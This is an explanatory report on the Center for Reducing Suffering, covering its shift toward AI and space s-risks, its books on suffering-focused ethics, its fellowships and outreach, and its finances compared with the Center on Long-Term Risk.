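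The doubts about capability have weakened considerably during 2026, as AI has continued to advance quickly. The doubts about influence are harder to dismiss, because faster progress does not make it clearer which intervention would reduce suffering. The essay recommends that CRS take AI seriously without letting it dominate, build a field of suffering-focused AI governance, support research on neglected topics such as artificial suffering, and be ready to act more directly if necessary.

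CRS was already interested in artificial suffering in late 2020, when it was considering a project on the moral status of artificial minds. There is no sign that the project grew into a campaign, and the question list leaves open whether such advocacy makes sense yet. CRS returned to the subject in a series of blog posts in spring 2026. In *The AI Welfare Question*, David Veldran observed that AI welfare, long dismissed as a fringe idea, was gaining serious attention. He cited a 2024 paper by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and others, who argue that uncertainty about whether some AI systems will deserve moral consideration is reason enough to treat their welfare as a policy issue now. A second post, *Basic Rights for AIs*, addressed people who have some concern for AI welfare but think that rights for current or near-future systems go too far.

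Other essays dealt with how AI might affect beings that already suffer. In February, Alistair Stewart argued that the laws and norms governing AI could help protect animals, but would not be enough without control over the goals of AI systems and agreement on what those goals should be. Leighton and Veldran (2026) argued in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* that an AI system that faithfully follows present values could preserve society's moral blind spots and even make them permanent. On this view, the usual aim of AI safety research, to make systems do what people want, does not address an important source of suffering.

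*The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance*, which Veldran posted on CRS's blog in July 2026, turns these concerns into a research programme. It proposes comparing problems by how much suffering is at stake, how solvable they are and how little attention they receive. Researchers would also study whether existing governance proposals, which often aim at national security or economic stability, could be changed to reduce suffering more effectively. CRS can do this work without predicting what form AI will take, because governments are already considering the proposals.

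In September 2026, the *About us* page of the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) listed two areas of work, suffering-focused ethics and practical priorities. By November it had added a third, on how advanced AI or expansion into space could lead to worst-case outcomes and how to reduce those risks. CRS is concerned about space because settling it could greatly increase the number of beings able to suffer.

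In November, CRS wrote in "Open Questions on AI and Space" that it expected both areas to be especially important in its near-term work, and that it would refine its priorities as it learned more. That month it also started an essay contest on space expansion and asked donors for $100,000 by March 2027 to hire one or two researchers, who would identify and develop ways to reduce s-risks through the governance of AI, space or both. A working group called the S-risk and AI Governance Exchange (SAGE) is due to start in January 2027.

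Most of this is consistent with the agnosticism in the Strategic Plan, which concerned how to influence AI rather than whether AI matters. That passage was still in the plan in August 2026. Hiring people to find interventions makes sense for an organisation that does not yet know which ones work, and a working group is the kind of field-building that the April essay recommended. CRS also continued to publish on political institutions and wild animals in 2026.

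CRS's priorities have nevertheless shifted. AI used to be one entry on a long list, but CRS is now raising money specifically for researchers on AI and space, with no similar appeal for work on malevolence or political reform. AI was also the most salient hypothesis in 2026, so by CRS's own account of human bias, it should be most careful here. Including space offers some protection against this bias, as does the promise to revise the research questions. Whether CRS remains open-ended will depend on how free the new researchers are to reach their own conclusions, including that the best way to reduce suffering lies outside both fields.

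## What the organisation has produced, and at what cost

In the 2020 thread, MichaelA asked Baumann to imagine that, ten years later, CRS had succeeded far beyond his expectations. Baumann replied that many more thoughtful people would then give considerable weight to reducing suffering and s-risks, whether or not they held strongly suffering-focused values. Research on s-risks would also have spread beyond a few effective altruists, for example into academia or other social movements. Failure would mean the ideas never caught on. He found the early feedback encouraging, though CRS had no procedure for measuring its impact.

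MichaelA pointed out that CLR might bring about the same success as CRS, making it hard to tell which group deserved credit. He thought this problem was even worse for longtermists who don't focus on suffering, since more groups could claim credit for their successes. He suggested that CRS run a small survey on the quality and impact of its work.

His objection applies mainly to large outcomes, such as a general rise in concern about s-risks, where it is hard to tell who caused the change. Smaller outcomes, such as an outside organisation recommending a CRS book, are easy to check. Baumann's ten years run until 2030, and most of the evidence so far concerns these smaller outcomes.

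### The books on ethics

Vinding's *Suffering-Focused Ethics* came out a few months before Baumann introduced CRS on the forum, and CRS cited it as part of its track record in its first fundraising appeal. In two central chapters, Vinding defends the view that no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering. He also tries to persuade readers who reject that view, and one chapter collects arguments from other moral traditions. CRS later turned this chapter into a short essay. One of its arguments starts from the Golden Rule: people in agony would want others to set aside almost everything else and help them, so they should do the same for others. This is a good argument for treating agony as urgent, but it doesn't settle whether preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness, because people also want others to make them happy.

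Teo Ajantaival, whom CRS hired as a researcher in 2021, addressed that question in a series of essays that became the book *Minimalist Axiologies* (2024). An axiology is a theory of what makes one outcome better than another. Many such theories add up the good things in an outcome and subtract the bad ones. Minimalist theories count only the bad things, such as suffering, and everything else has value for its role in preventing or reducing them.

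The difference matters when philosophers compare whole populations. Suppose one world contains 1,000 very happy people, each with a wellbeing of +100, for a total of 100,000. A second world contains 1,000 people in torment at −100 each and 300,000 people who never suffer and are very slightly happy, at +1 each. Its total is 300,000 − 100,000 = 200,000, so a theory that adds happiness and subtracts suffering ranks it above the first world. Philosophers call this the very repugnant conclusion. Under a minimalist theory that counts only suffering, the first world is better because it contains none, while the second contains 100,000 units, and no number of slightly happy people can change that ranking.

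Minimalist theories also have awkward implications. If mild pains add up, sparing a huge number of people a mild pain can justify tormenting a few. Ajantaival argues that this is less repugnant than tormenting some people to make others happy, because the torment at least prevents other suffering.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell raises a different objection, that any adequate moral theory must rank a utopia above an empty void, whereas a minimalist theory cannot rank anything above a world with nothing bad in it. Ajantaival emphasises that lives can have great positive value through their effects on others. That is a good answer to the worry that minimalism makes real lives worthless, since real people affect many others, but it does not answer Chappell, because an empty universe contains nobody who needs help. People with suffering-focused views can avoid his objection by giving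 happiness some value of its own, but then they are no longer minimalists.

CRS has also published replies to academic critics. Johan Gustafsson, for instance, accepted that many objections to negative utilitarianism have counterparts that apply to classical utilitarianism, so he looked for counterexamples that have no such counterpart. CRS replied that his counterexamples do have counterparts, and that these counterparts are worse for classical utilitarianism.

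Vinding's most recent book, *Compassionate Purpose* (2026), is about the people who work to reduce suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) described it as "ethics meets self-help", with evidence-based advice on the personal challenges of that work. The subject suits CRS, which wants to build a community able to act decades from now, since people who burn out will not be there to help. CRS first planned to publish the book in 2024, but at the end of that year Vinding had finished 10 of its 16 chapters, according to *CRS Fundraiser 2024* (2024).

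### Politics, s-risks and malevolent people

In *Reasoned Politics* (2022), Vinding proposes that people approach political questions by first reflecting on which values a policy should serve, and then looking at the evidence on which policies serve them. Two people arguing about prison sentences, for example, might find that they disagree about whether criminals deserve to suffer, which crime statistics cannot settle. If they find instead that they both just want less crime, the statistics can help. Vinding then applies this method with reducing suffering as the main value. Readers who don't share that value can still use the method, but they have less reason to accept his conclusions.

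Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst* appeared in October 2022. He wrote it mainly for longtermist effective altruists, because he thought they somewhat neglected s-risks and had no single comprehensive introduction to the subject. The book explains what s-risks are, argues there are strong reasons to make them a top priority, and discusses how to prevent them.

The idea that has perhaps spread most widely comes from a 2020 article by Baumann and David Althaus of CLR. They pointed out that dictators such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao seem to have combined several dangerous traits, including narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. People with these traits often seek power and are sometimes good at getting it, and future technology could let one of them do more damage or rule for much longer. Althaus and Baumann therefore recommended developing tests for these traits that are hard to cheat, and political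 reforms to keep such people out of power. The tests are the difficult part, because people can lie on a questionnaire and politicians would have to agree to be tested.

The Center for Reducing Suffering shares the credit for this article with CLR, which later covered malevolent people in its own fellowship. In June 2021 Juliette Ferrer, a reader of the 2020 thread, wrote that she was preparing a grant proposal on the topic with an Australian university. Baumann, who had hoped for this kind of academic interest, put her in touch with Althaus.

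### Who has taken up the work

Effective altruists have noticed the books. Baumann's announcement of *Avoiding the Worst* received 293 points from readers' votes on the EA Forum. Vinding's posts about *Suffering-Focused Ethics* and *Reasoned Politics* received 105 and 99, and Ajantaival's about *Minimalist Axiologies* received 60. Votes are a weak measure, since people can vote for an announcement without reading the book.

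In 2023, the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) reported that 80,000 Hours had added *Avoiding the Worst* to its page on s-risks, and that Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, had added it to its recommended resources. Baumann also discussed s-risks on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. These successes are better evidence of CRS's influence than a general change of opinion would be, because they involve its own book and one of its founders.

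But they do not take the work far beyond effective altruism, and much of CRS's outreach has also taken place inside the movement. In 2024 it gave away 250 copies of *Avoiding the Worst* at an effective altruism conference in London and more than 100 books at another in the Nordic countries. It reported distributing thousands of books that year through all channels, but did not say how many people read them.

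There is less to report from academia. CRS said in 2020 that leading philosophers had endorsed *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, but its annual reviews for 2021 to 2024 mention no academic reviews or citations of its books. Some philosophers take the subject seriously. Andreas Mogensen's 2022 paper "The weight of suffering" explores an argument that some suffering is so bad that no amount of wellbeing can compensate for it. CRS published comments on the paper, but nothing suggests that CRS prompted it. CRS still described suffering-focused views as "highly neglected" in academia when it announced a course on them in 2026. After six years, it has avoided the failure Baumann described but is still far from the success he described.

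### From writing to teaching

At the end of 2024, CRS said it would focus more on practical themes, accessible writing and community building. It had just run its first online fellowship on s-risks, a free six-week course that began in September and took two to four hours a week. Participants studied the arguments for and against focusing on s-risks, ways to reduce them, possible careers, and how to stay motivated and mentally healthy.

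CLR already ran an s-risk fellowship, which focused on specific dangers such as AI conflict and malevolent people. CRS said in *Announcing a New S-Risk Introductory Fellowship* that its own would be broader and might prepare people for CLR's. This is sensible cooperation, but it makes MichaelA's question harder to answer, because if someone takes both fellowships and becomes an s-risk researcher, both organisations can reasonably claim some of the credit.

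CRS planned two more fellowships for 2025, one on s-risks and one on ethics, but delayed both until 2026. It invited applications for a second s-risk course starting in February (Roy-Stang, 2025, *Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) S-Risk Introductory Fellowship applications are open!*). The ethics course ran in July and August, with weekly 90-minute discussions in small groups and a week on objections. CRS offered about 50 to 60 places, and certificates for participants who attended at least five of the six sessions and met the other requirements (Center for Reducing Suffering, *Intro to Suffering-Focused Ethics*).

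These figures describe capacity, not attendance. CRS reported that it had completed the first fellowship but did not say how many people took part, and there are no known figures for how many people finished any of the courses or what they did afterwards. Because CRS wants more thoughtful people to work on suffering, these figures would be the most useful information it could publish.

CRS started a survey in December 2025, though not the kind MichaelA had suggested. In *Help Shape the Future of CRS Programming*, Roy-Stang (2025) asked readers which programmes they would join and what might stop them. CRS can use the answers to design courses, but not to judge whether earlier ones worked. The theory of change that CRS updated that month has a similar limitation, since it sets out what CRS expects its work to achieve.

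CRS also started a Substack newsletter in late 2025 with weekly posts, many of them by David Veldran, a doctoral student in philosophy at the University of Pittsburgh. It planned a video course on s-risks for early 2024 and then for early 2025, but in its plans for 2026 it mentioned video only as a format to experiment with.

### Money and staff

In its first appeal, in late 2020, the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) asked for £60,000 to hire one or two people, free up time for research and build a reserve of about a year's costs. CRS hired two people and paid four interns in 2021, but ended the year with £1,388, according to its *2021 Year in Review and Our Plans for 2022* (2022).

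Donations to CRS more than doubled in 2022, and it carried about £70,000 into the next year, according to its *Year in Review 2022* (2023). Its income then fell again, though its spending stayed fairly steady.

| Period | Donations | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £77,803 | £81,477 |
| 2022 | £171,067 | £101,866 |
| 2023 | £102,550 | £110,760 |
| January to October 2024 | unclear | £89,939 |

The 2023 figures come from the final accounts of the Center for Reducing Suffering. Donations for 2024 are unclear because the center's *2024 Financial Report* (2024) repeats the previous year's income, apparently by mistake. In July 2026 the center had still not added a later report to its transparency page.

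CRS spent about £384,000 in just under four years. Salaries made up at least nine-tenths of spending in the years with a detailed breakdown. Over the whole period, CRS published *Reasoned Politics*, *Avoiding the Worst*, *Minimalist Axiologies* and a collection of Vinding's essays, and ran its first fellowship.

In November 2025 CRS said its budget was usually about $125,000 a year, but it expected to need at least $200,000 for 2026 because four new people had joined Vinding, Baumann and Alistair Webster, who handled communications. A reader on the forum asked how seven people could cost so little, when some organisations would pay that much to one person. Baumann answered that many of them worked part-time, making only about five full-time positions, that pay was moderate, and that he did not need a regular salary. The $200,000 comes to about $40,000 per full-time position, before subtracting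 other costs. The accounts therefore understate what the work would cost if CRS had to replace Baumann with a paid researcher.

By November 2026 the team had shrunk to about three full-time positions. Vinding decided to leave that year, and Ada Sevimli, one of the four people who joined in 2025, was no longer on the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) team page in July. CRS has given no known reason for the overall fall, but money may have played a part. *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) said that $100,000 would let CRS keep key staff and $200,000 would support the equivalent of three full-time people, so even a fully successful appeal might not have paid for five. The $100,000 that CRS now wants by March 2027 would pay for one or two new researchers, which could bring the team back to four or five full-time positions.

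The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has worked on a much larger scale than CRS. For 2023, it set fundraising goals of $750,000, $2.17 million and $3.18 million, depending on how much financial security and growth donors wanted to support. Even the smallest goal was more than five times what CRS spent that year. CLR also had more to pay for, including the grants, workshops, coaching and scholarships listed in its *Trustees' report* (2023). For 2026, CLR sought another $400,000 to complete its budget (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025).

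The two organisations also depend on different donors. The Center on Long-Term Risk receives money from individuals and from institutions such as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. CRS said in late 2025 that all of its funding came from individuals. No single large funder can therefore shape its priorities, but CRS has to raise its budget from many people every year, and in 2025 it was looking into applying for outside grants.
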